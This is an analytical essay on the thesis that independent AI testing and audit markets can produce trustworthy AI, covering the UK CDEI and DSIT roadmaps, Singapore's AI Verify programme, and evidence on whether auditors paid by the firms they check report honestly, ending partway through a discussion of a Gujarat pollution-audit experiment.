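# The AI assurance ecosystem thesis: independent testing and audit markets as a route to trustworthy AI

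## The 2021 roadmap and its argument for an assurance market

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system and the organisation behind it, then telling others whether the system deserves their trust. The term comes from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's financial statements so that investors can rely on them without seeing the books. Supporters of the assurance ecosystem thesis argue that a market of independent testers, auditors and certifiers can do the same for AI, allowing buyers and the public to tell good systems from bad ones.

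The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) made the case for an AI assurance market in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published on 8 December 2021 with an extended version. The CDEI was a government expert body on data and AI, with specialist staff and an outside advisory board. Roger Taylor, its outgoing chair, wrote in the centre's *Two year review* (2021) that he had taken the job convinced that ethics and innovation need not conflict, and the roadmap is based on the same belief.

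The CDEI was already developing the roadmap in April 2021, when it described the plan in a blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the UK government committed to publishing the roadmap. Since 2018 ministers had left AI to existing sector regulators and rejected a blanket AI law, and they were about to reconsider that position in a White Paper. Assurance suited ministers because it offered checks without a new statute. The strategy gave more practical reasons. Firms had begun to sell assurance services, but in a fragmented way, and public bodies such as the Committee on Standards in Public Life had called for better coordination. Britain, with its strength in law and professional services, might also profit from selling assurance. In his foreword to the roadmap, Chris Philp, the technology minister, called assurance a "market-based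 complement to more formal regulation".

The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 added another reason for an assurance market. Suppliers of many high-risk systems would assess their own compliance and could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. In *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need* (2021), the CDEI objected that some requirements, such as "sufficiently representative" data, were vague. Vague rules and heavy fines would burden small firms most, which the CDEI thought made a working assurance ecosystem urgent.

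The CDEI envisioned a thriving and effective UK ecosystem within five years, which means by December 2026. It wrote that the new industry could be worth several billion pounds if it followed the path of British cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. This forecast is hard to assess because the CDEI never said how many audits, providers or buyers would count as thriving, and its estimate of the industry's value depends on growth like that of cyber security.

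### From trust to a market

The CDEI's argument begins by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures. People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. A hospital shows what the CDEI called misplaced trust if it relies on a bad diagnostic tool and harms its patients, and unjustified mistrust if it refuses a good tool and loses the benefit. The goal is justified trust, where people rely on systems that deserve it. An honest assurance market will therefore sometimes lower trust and stop sales. The launch announcement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap* (2021), focused on increasing the use of AI, promising a "step change in adoption".

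Buyers cannot easily sort good AI systems from bad on their own, because they face what the CDEI called an information problem and a communication problem. Evaluating a system reliably takes skills and access that most buyers lack. The evidence must then be put in a form that its readers can use, since a developer's table of error rates means little to a rejected job applicant.

The supplier of an AI system knows it best but also gains most from a good report. The CDEI calls the supplier the first party, or responsible party, meaning whoever answers for the system. The second party is the assurance user, typically an executive deciding whether to buy. The CDEI judged that checks by either party would often fail to produce justified trust because both have business interests at stake. Regulators have no such interests, but they lack the capacity to check everything, and relying on them alone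 would cause assurance to fall behind demand and hold up innovation. The CDEI wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk, contentious or novel cases.

Independent third-party assurance providers, who neither supply nor use the system, therefore do most of the checking. A market of such providers creates its own information problem, because a buyer who cannot judge an AI system probably cannot judge an auditor either. The CDEI proposed supporting institutions to address this. Standards would give everyone the same reference points, a profession would set expectations of skill and conduct, and accreditation bodies would "check the checkers".

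An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's statement that a certifier, tester or auditor is competent. For example, the UK Accreditation Service accredits laboratories that test for asbestos, as the CDEI explained in its blog post on the plan for the roadmap.

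The weak step in this argument is the inference that a third party should provide assurance because suppliers have an interest in the result. An auditor whom the supplier picks and pays has an interest too, and the CDEI proposed no rule on who should pick and pay auditors.

### One engagement, worked through

The CDEI took its five elements of an assurance engagement from accounting: a three-party relationship, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

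A supermarket chain wants to buy a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for shop jobs. The vendor is the responsible party, the chain is the assurance user, and a testing firm is the assurance provider. The applicants have none of these roles, although the result matters most to them.

Testers must be able to identify and measure the subject matter consistently. They can test whether a hiring tool shortlists applicants with South Asian names less often than equally qualified applicants with white British names, but whether the tool is "fair" is too vague a question.

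Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the result. Before testing starts, the chain and the vendor agree that the lower shortlisting rate must be at least 90% of the higher one.

For evidence, the testers write 2,000 pairs of CVs, identical within each pair except for the name, and run them all through the tool. Twenty pairs would not be sufficient, because sufficiency is about quantity. The evidence must also be appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Testing 2,000 pairs of accountants' CVs, or testing last year's version of the tool, would produce plenty of evidence, but it would be irrelevant. The tool shortlists 600 of the CVs with white British names (30%) and 480 of those with South Asian names (24%), so the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.8.

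This version of the tool therefore does not meet the criterion when used for these jobs. The chain can reject it or ask the vendor to fix it.

Even in this simple case, somebody has to decide which technique suits which concern and what result is good enough. The two companies set the 90% pass mark themselves, and the tool would have passed if they had chosen 80%. The paired test would also miss a tool that marks down career breaks, because both CVs in a pair contain the same break, yet such a tool might reject far more women than men.

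### Techniques and standards

The CDEI arranged the techniques on a scale from ambiguous to certain. Impact assessment, at the ambiguous end, tries to anticipate a system's effects on people before it is deployed. Canada's government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Impact evaluation asks similar questions after deployment. Bias audits, such as the paired CVs above, come next, followed by compliance audits, which examine whether a firm follows its own policies and the law. Certification is next, followed by conformity assessment, which checks a product against specified expectations before it reaches the market. Performance testing measures a system against a numerical benchmark. Formal verification, at the certain end, is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement. It works only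 when the requirement is exact, so nobody can use it to prove that a CV tool's shortlists are fair.

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, a CDEI blog post from April 2021, separates compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do. The CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance. For risk assurance, it considered them a useful source of expertise, but a firm could do the work itself. The CDEI complained that people used "audit" loosely for both, so a buyer might mistake an exploratory exercise for proof that a system had passed.

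The CDEI distinguished four types of standard. Foundational standards define terms. Process standards describe how an organisation should manage its work; the main example was ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard then in draft. Measurement standards define how to measure a quantity such as accuracy or bias. Performance standards set the threshold for an acceptable result.

The CDEI put process and measurement standards ahead of performance standards, although buyers would presumably want performance standards first, to know whether a system is good enough. A performance threshold means nothing until people agree on what they are measuring, and in 2021 researchers had many competing definitions of bias, and the number was growing. Even with an agreed measure, the acceptable level varies with the setting, and a medical system needs far greater accuracy than most. Process is also easier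 to observe than outcomes. The CDEI drew a comparison with early sustainability schemes, which certified farming practices because inspectors could observe them more easily than a farm's effect on the environment.

A drawback of this order is that the vendor in the illustration could hold a management-system certificate and still sell the tool that failed. The CDEI replied that systems would need both management-system checks and performance tests, because performance tests also have a limit in that they show whether a system meets its requirements but not whether those requirements were sensible. It added that most accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements rather than to errors in coding or testing. It admitted that, until there were accepted standards, AI "auditing" was closer to advice.

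Standards were one of six areas in which the CDEI wanted action.

| Priority area | Problem in 2021 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Buyers ask mainly about risks to their reputation | Firms learn which risks they answer for, and demand evidence on them |
| Market | Young, fragmented and centred on developers' needs | Government, regulators and firms shape a competitive market |
| Standards | A crowd of projects, many of little use for assurance | Common measurement and management-system standards |
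| Profession | No clear model | Existing professional and accreditation bodies develop one |
| Regulation | A few regulators have promising schemes | Regulators turn their concerns into guidelines that others can check against |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Firms make room for outside researchers, as in cyber security |

### What the CDEI meant by a "regulatory market"

The CDEI said the result would be an agile "regulatory market" of for-profit and non-profit services that would support regulators while letting industry move quickly. It gave no source for the phrase, which already had a precise meaning in a proposal by Jack Clark of OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto.

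*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) gave government a much larger role. Under its proposal, the government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, and every car company would have to buy the services of one of them. Companies could choose and switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They would not compete on how safe the cars must be, because each would keep its licence only by achieving the government's outcome. Each regulator would choose its own methods. It might require a live feed of vehicle data, for example, and it could collect fines.

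The CDEI kept the private providers but dropped most of the rest. Its market had no general duty to buy assurance, no licences and no state-set outcomes for providers to meet. It expected firms to seek assurance because of customers, reputation, worries about whether their systems worked, and existing legal obligations. It did not expect accreditation of individual practitioners to become universal or mandatory, and thought this was probably good because a compulsory scheme could keep new providers out.

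Clark and Hadfield justified the compulsion by arguing that private regulators who sell to AI companies will be tempted to help their customers cheat, so the government must monitor results and be able to revoke licences. They thought this manageable, since the state would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They also recognised that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI. Clark and Hadfield returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), stressing that such markets would draw on the practical knowledge of people inside industry. Assurance providers in the CDEI's looser version would face the same temptation to help customers cheat, but the government would have no licence to revoke.

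### What the CDEI conceded

In the extended version of its roadmap, the CDEI warned of "ethics washing", in which firms commission assurance selectively to improve their reputation. It noted that many existing services already concentrated on the risks most visible to the public. It called for clear requirements, "whether regulatory or non-regulatory", across the full range of risks, and some means of holding firms to them. This leaves open the hard question of who would enforce the requirements.

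The CDEI expected some tensions to persist even in a mature ecosystem, including conflicts of interest and gaming. In its example of gaming, members of the public who are told too much about how a system works adjust their inputs to suit it, as a job applicant might fill a CV with words that a screening tool rewards. Developers and the executives who buy from them would each prefer the other to take the blame for bad decisions. Regulators may want specific rules that they can enforce, while ministers are reluctant to set any.

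A more basic obstacle is that companies may refuse to give outside auditors access to their models and data for fear of losing trade secrets, and auditors without access have little to report. Privacy also conflicts with fairness, because testing whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on ethnicity. The CDEI thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely. It expected individual assessors to keep making the judgements about a system's effects on society, which makes those judgements slow and hard to scale.

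The CDEI also named two failures of mature assurance ecosystems. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities that turned out nearly worthless. The CDEI argued that a well-functioning ecosystem, given constant vigilance, makes such failures "the exception rather than the rule", but it supported this with no figures for how often assurance fails. The rating agencies are the more awkward case for its argument because they were the kind of assessors the CDEI hoped to foster, private and expert with a long record. Clark and Hadfield recount that John Moody was grading railroad bonds in 1909.

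### An early critique from inside the industry

*Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, was one of the early detailed responses. In the conflict-of-interest statement, all six authors disclose that they worked for Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI risk assessment and assurance, so these critics had a direct stake in the market's growth. Three also had posts at University College London and one at Goldsmiths. The CDEI had used Holistic AI as its example of a risk-assessment provider.

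They supported the project but doubted its analogies to accounting and cyber security. Both are mature fields with settled rules and certificates, they argued, and neither is as broad as AI. They added that standards take years to write, so new techniques may overtake them before they can reduce much harm. Their commercial position does little to explain this objection, which affects the whole plan because the CDEI made standards the foundation for everything else.

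Barrance and colleagues wrote that until proper certification exists, providers give "implicit accreditation", meaning that by vouching for a system they in effect take on the risk and responsibility if it fails. They wanted a way to share that risk with the developer. An assurance company has an interest in carrying less liability, but a provider with nothing to lose from a bad report has less reason to write a careful one.

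The authors went further than the CDEI on access. British companies had no duty to be open about their algorithms, and the authors thought that useful research on deployed systems would require either a legal mandate or a change of culture. To show the risk of waiting for the culture to change, they cited HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, which published an explanation of its system only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. A mandate would also make auditors' services easier to deliver and sell.

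## What Britain and Singapore have built since 2021

Britain and Singapore have both acted on the idea that outside checking can make AI trustworthy. British officials began by trying to grow a market of assurance firms and a profession to staff it, while technical standards are still being developed. Singapore's officials first wrote tests and tried them on companies' products, then began to accredit the firms that do the testing.

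### The British market, as DSIT counted it

After the 2021 roadmap, the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Up to early 2024 it mostly produced guidance, including a portfolio of assurance techniques, an introduction to AI assurance and advice for firms buying AI recruitment tools.

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024, was the first attempt to measure the market. It combined an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics with an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews with senior executives, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, and that they employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value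 of what firms produce minus the value of the goods and services used to produce it.

Most of those 524 firms are not independent auditors. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and even they do not all audit, since the market also includes advice, training and software tools. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. The largest group is the 225 AI developers, whose own claims the CDEI thought buyers could not simply accept. Another 182 are diversified firms that offer assurance among other services, and 33 are companies that use AI and do their assurance in-house. Participants in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer, and DSIT concluded that Britain needed more third-party assurance.

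The number of specialist companies seems to have grown. A 2023 government study found just 17, though some of the increase to 84 may come from a more thorough search.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives two different counts of assurance companies. The minister's foreword gives 524, and about a page later the roadmap gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which DSIT attributes to the November 2024 analysis. The text of that analysis does not contain the figure 161, and no combination of its four groups adds up to it. The term "UK-based" may mean that the larger number includes foreign firms selling in Britain, but DSIT has not explained the difference. Neither number shows how many independent firms in Britain will audit an AI system.

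DSIT found much the same weakness in demand that the CDEI had described three years before: most customers wanted assurance to protect their reputations. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but far fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Members of the public had little desire to read about assurance and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark, so it matters a good deal whether the mark is reliable.

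### Two forecasts for 2035

In 2024 DSIT wrote that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The figure assumes growth at about the rate of the previous five years, and DSIT said the market could reach it even if many market barriers remained. The study's foreword, however, said the market could pass that level "if action is taken". Ten months later the roadmap gave a forecast of £18.8 billion in GVA by 2035, provided that barriers to widespread AI adoption were addressed.

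That is nearly three times as much from the same starting point of £1.01 billion. If both forecasts refer to GVA, the first implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024 and the second about 30%. DSIT did not compare the two or explain how the larger one was calculated. They most likely describe different futures, one in which past growth continues and one in which British firms take up AI much faster. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that people buy more of it when they use more AI.

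The jump from £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion is therefore not evidence that the assurance market did better between the two publications. Both forecasts are still in use. When the government launched its assurance consortium in June 2026, the announcement published by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, gave the £18.8 billion figure. The same announcement quoted a director of the trade association techUK on six-fold growth over the next decade, which matches the older forecast.

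### Why DSIT chose to build a profession

DSIT had promised its roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025. It started from the premise that customers could not tell good assurance from bad. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

DSIT considered three ways to vouch for quality. In the earlier paired-CV example, professional certification or registration would cover the individual tester, and process certification would cover the test method. Under accreditation, UKAS would vouch for the testing firm's competence and impartiality.

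Process certification is attractive because two firms using the same certified method should get comparable results. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already sells an algorithm-auditing service that uses an international standard to measure bias. But DSIT thought certification could be slow and expensive. It cited the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. Assurance jobs are also often bespoke and combine several processes. Because methods are still changing, certification might give a false impression of consensus or discourage firms from improving approved methods.

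The shortage of standards hindered accreditation. UKAS needs requirements to assess a firm against, and general ones would be hard to write because assurance providers do such different work. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard does not cover whether a given system works.

DSIT judged that professionalising the AI assurance workforce had the greatest near-term potential. It saw a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for the cyber security workforce. BCS had also called for a register of AI assurance professionals. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession straight away, so it wanted to start with a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification or registration would follow, perhaps beginning with auditors because auditing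 is relatively mature.

The choice is defensible, but DSIT's objection to the alternatives also applies to it. It is hard to say what a qualified auditor must know if nobody has settled how to audit a system. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, that firms mostly train them in-house, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work. A profession can teach judgement for cases the rules don't cover, as medicine does. But a buyer would still learn only that the person who tested the hiring tool was competent. DSIT put certification of AI products outside the scope of the exercise.

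### The consortium and the missing fund

The roadmap's main instrument is the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 for an initial one-year term. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a technologist, chairs it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Two independent experts also sit on the consortium, and techUK runs an industry advisory group.

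These bodies know the subject, but several stand to gain from the result. BCS, which wanted a register, now leads the group that will design the process for one. UKAS provides accreditation, and BSI provides certification. Such interests are normal when a profession is being formed, but they give the members a reason to favour more credentials whether or not credentials improve audits.

The consortium has three core tasks for its first year:

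- a voluntary code of ethics for people who do AI assurance
- a framework of the skills and competencies they need
- a map of the information that providers need from the companies they assess, as a basis for later guidelines

BCS has since described five workstreams. Of the two additions, one covers data standards and international compatibility, and the other covers the longer-term route to a recognised profession, including whether to certify or register practitioners.

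As far as public accounts show, the consortium had finished none of the three by the autumn. techUK's *One year on*, marking the roadmap's anniversary, described all three as underway. On 24 September, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh that the consortium would "help build some of the foundations for this emerging profession". O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026) reports that Logan also conceded that people still use the term assurance in slightly different ways. The consortium has until mid-2027, so it is not late. But the CDEI had hoped for a thriving ecosystem by December 2026, and the profession meant to support it had no published code by then.

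The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund appears not to have opened for applications or made any awards. DSIT intended it to pay for new ways of assuring highly capable AI systems, and said the first round would open in spring 2026. In March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government was still establishing the fund. The OECD's policy database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still listed the spending as future when it was updated on 28 July. DSIT has funded this kind of work before. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge gave over £500,000 to four teams developing bias audits, and their results are public.

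The government also announced on 22 July 2026, some six weeks after the consortium's launch, that it was breaking up DSIT, the fund's sponsor. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. It does not mention assurance, so it is unclear who is now responsible for that policy area, though it may have moved with AI strategy.

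Larger sums have gone to testing by the state. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October, nearly eleven times the whole Innovation Fund. The institute's work may well produce methods that private firms can use, but state testing is a different model from the CDEI's market of independent firms.

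### Singapore starts with the test

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced the AI Verify testing toolkit in May 2022, less than six months after the CDEI's roadmap. The two programmes share an idea, but their timing does not show that one came from the other. DSIT did later cite Singapore's assurance pilot, in its 2025 roadmap, as an example of what other countries were funding.

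AI Verify covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. For most of them, the toolkit relies on process checks, in which the company answers questions about what it has done and points to documents as evidence. Fairness, explainability and robustness also have technical tests that run on the model.

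The vendor of the hiring tool, for instance, would load its model and a set of test CVs for which the right decisions are known. The fairness test would compare the tool's errors across ethnic groups. The explainability test would estimate how much each feature of a CV contributed to the decision, and the robustness test would alter the inputs slightly to see whether performance fell. For data governance, the vendor would have to provide records of where its training data came from. The software would then produce a report the vendor could show customers.

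The company runs all this on its own computers and chooses the model and the data. In the CDEI's terms, this is first-party assurance with a common format. AI Verify does not certify anything. IMDA set no ethical threshold for a system to pass and warned that a tested system might still be biased or unsafe. The original technical tests suited conventional models that classify things or predict numbers, and could not handle the chatbots that arrived within months. IMDA published a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

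The argument for this approach is that it gives people specific results to question. A customer who receives an AI Verify report can ask why one group's error rate is higher, whereas a code of ethics would not provide that information. Britain also planned a self-assessment, AI Management Essentials, but DSIT designed it to examine how an organisation manages AI, without testing the model.

### From self-testing to accredited testers

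Singapore brought in outside testers with the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to test whole applications in the settings where people would use them. A language model can do well on a general benchmark and still fail inside a product, because the product adds its own instructions, documents and software around the model.

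The organisers drew four main lessons. Deciding what to test was a substantial part of the work, because the risks that matter depend on how the application is used. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers had to create it. They also needed to examine the application's internal steps as well as its final answers. If a staff chatbot gives the wrong holiday allowance, it may have fetched the wrong page of the handbook or misread the right one, and these faults need different fixes. Finally, testers often used one language model to grade another's answers, which saves a lot of labour but needs careful design and checking against human judgement.

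These lessons support the CDEI's view that measurement has to come before pass marks. They also suggest that assurance will be hard to sell cheaply, because so much of the work has to start again for each application. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test real products when the deployer cooperates. But it had only 17 participants, all of them willing, so it cannot show how often products on the market would fail, or what happens when a deployer does not want to know how its product performs.

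IMDA and the Foundation followed the pilot in July 2025 with a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, an ongoing version where deployers and testers can work together on newer risks, including those of AI agents that take actions for their users. The practical experience is also relevant to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard for assessing the quality of generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text. A finished standard would allow testing firms to be held to a common method, which DSIT found Britain lacked.

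Singapore already accredits firms that test AI. Under its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, the Foundation assesses testing firms against set criteria and accredits those that meet them for one year. The first group had five firms. DSIT had set aside a similar option as premature. The one-year limit partly addresses DSIT's concern, because a firm whose methods have become outdated must soon be reassessed. Accreditation applies to the tester, so customers must still read the test report to find out whether the product is any good.

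## Whether auditors paid by the firms they check report honestly

Accreditation and training can show that a tester is competent, but not that the tester will write a damaging report about a customer who can hire someone else next year. Accounting, which the CDEI took as its model, has the same problem because companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. Four safeguards help keep those auditors honest, and AI assurance had none of them in 2021.

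| Support | Financial audit in Britain | AI assurance in 2021 | AI assurance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to have an audit | Yes, for companies above a certain size | No general duty | No general duty in Britain; narrow ones elsewhere, such as New York City's for hiring tools |
| Settled standards | Yes, for accounts and for audits | Main management standard still in draft | ISO/IEC 42001 for management; no agreed pass marks for most systems |
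| Licensed and liable auditors | Yes | No | Voluntary accreditation in Singapore; a voluntary British code in preparation |
| Regulator over the auditors | Yes, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) | No | None in Britain |

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, traces how these supports developed. English law first required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no organised profession, common standards or set training. American accountants began to organise around 1900, but independent audits became standard in American markets only in the 1930s, after Congress required public companies to publish audited accounts. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress added a body to oversee auditors. In both countries the law did much to create demand for audits, whereas DSIT is trying to build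 the profession without a legal duty to be audited.

Accountants already have a standard that could cover part of AI assurance. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, said in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors could apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, to AI, but she thought it debatable whether that would be enough. ISAE 3000 covers how an auditor plans the work and gathers evidence, but it sets no limit on how much a CV tool's shortlisting rates may differ between ethnic groups.

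### Carillion and the limits of the accounting model

Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018 even though all four supports were in place. KPMG had audited it since 1999, earning about £29 million in fees, and had never qualified its opinion. KPMG approved Carillion's 2016 accounts in March 2017, and four months later Carillion cut the value of its contracts by £845 million. The FRC fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 after finding that its auditors did not properly challenge Carillion's managers and missed signs that the core business was losing money.

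Carillion's audit fees averaged about £1.5 million a year, and KPMG's British firm had annual revenue of over £2 billion, so the firm could have survived losing Carillion. The partner in charge of an audit is under more pressure than the firm, because a partner has only a few clients and needs their managers' cooperation every year. The partner can favour a client without being bribed, by giving it the benefit of the doubt on a few large contracts.

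One case cannot prove that the fees caused the failure, because auditors also miss things through carelessness. But carelessness is a poor explanation for KPMG staff later misleading FRC inspectors who were reviewing the firm's audits of Carillion and another company. A tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million for this in 2022.

Carillion's collapse led to several official reviews. In 2018, Sir John Kingman recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) with a stronger regulator with statutory powers. The Competition and Markets Authority considered having an independent body appoint auditors, but in 2019 it preferred closer supervision of the company committees that choose them. In July 2024, the government promised a draft bill to create the new regulator, but ministers appear to have shelved it in January 2026. The FRC still regulates auditors, and large British companies still choose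 and pay their own.

### Comfort and audit washing

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can fail even when nobody is corrupt. An auditor can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its control systems instead, such as policies and records. The organisation gets better at keeping records, and readers are reassured by the report although nobody has looked closely at the work itself. When an audit fails, people tend to blame that auditor and call for more auditing. Power relied on history and examples more than on measurement, so his book doesn't show how common the problem is.

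Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, is open to Power's objection. Product tests are less open to it, because good paperwork would not have changed the 0.8 ratio in the paired-CV example.

Goodman and Tréhu use "audit washing" to mean claiming credit from an inadequate audit. They argue that AI is especially prone to it because nobody has settled who may audit a system, what they must examine, for what purpose and against which standard. One of their examples is Google, which had to obtain outside privacy assessments under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that one implied perfect compliance during a period when courts ruled against Google several times, in some cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law.

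Audits of hiring tools are closer to the CDEI's market. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report. Its competitor pymetrics paid academics for an audit and helped frame their questions. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, which the company marketed as a third-party audit.

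Facebook's civil rights audit shows that paid auditors can criticize their clients. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in 2020, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy had a public reputation to protect, and the report was likely to attract attention, whereas an audit of a CV-screening tool might not. The audit's weakness was that Facebook did not have to act on it, and its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

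People in the field shared some of these worries. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. They interviewed ten leading figures, including Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Of their 152 survey respondents, only 56 had taken part in an AI audit. According to a passage quoted in The Nexus' *Algorithmic Justice League audits the auditors*, 65% of the auditors thought it important to analyse real-world harm and 41% thought it important to involve the people a system might hurt, but they rarely did either.

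According to the Digital Government Hub's summary of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, there is a consensus in favour of mandatory independent audits and public disclosure of the results. Auditors would profit from a mandate, so their support for one is weak evidence that it would work. Their support for disclosure is more persuasive, because disclosure would expose their own work to criticism.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also define independence more strictly than the CDEI. They count an auditor under contract to the company as a second party, and reserve "third party" for people with no contract, such as journalists and academics. Under their definition, much of the CDEI's market would not be third-party assurance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.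 People with no contract have little influence over the field.

### Evidence from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 American audit schemes, for subjects ranging from children's products to nursing homes. Ten use third parties. In six of these, including financial audit, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, who needs accreditation. In the other four, including nursing-home inspections, a regulator chooses the auditors, who are public inspectors.

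Raji and colleagues also reviewed research on how paid inspectors behave. Vehicle owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that exceeded emissions limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly might reduce this familiarity, but evidence from accounting was mixed, since a new auditor also knows less about the company.

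Because of this evidence, Raji and colleagues favoured letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also proposed an oversight board to set rules on independence, such as whether auditors may sell other services to the companies they audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India tested both ideas. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around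 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an alternative. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

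- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which would cover the average cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

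Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, but re-checks found that 59% of readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

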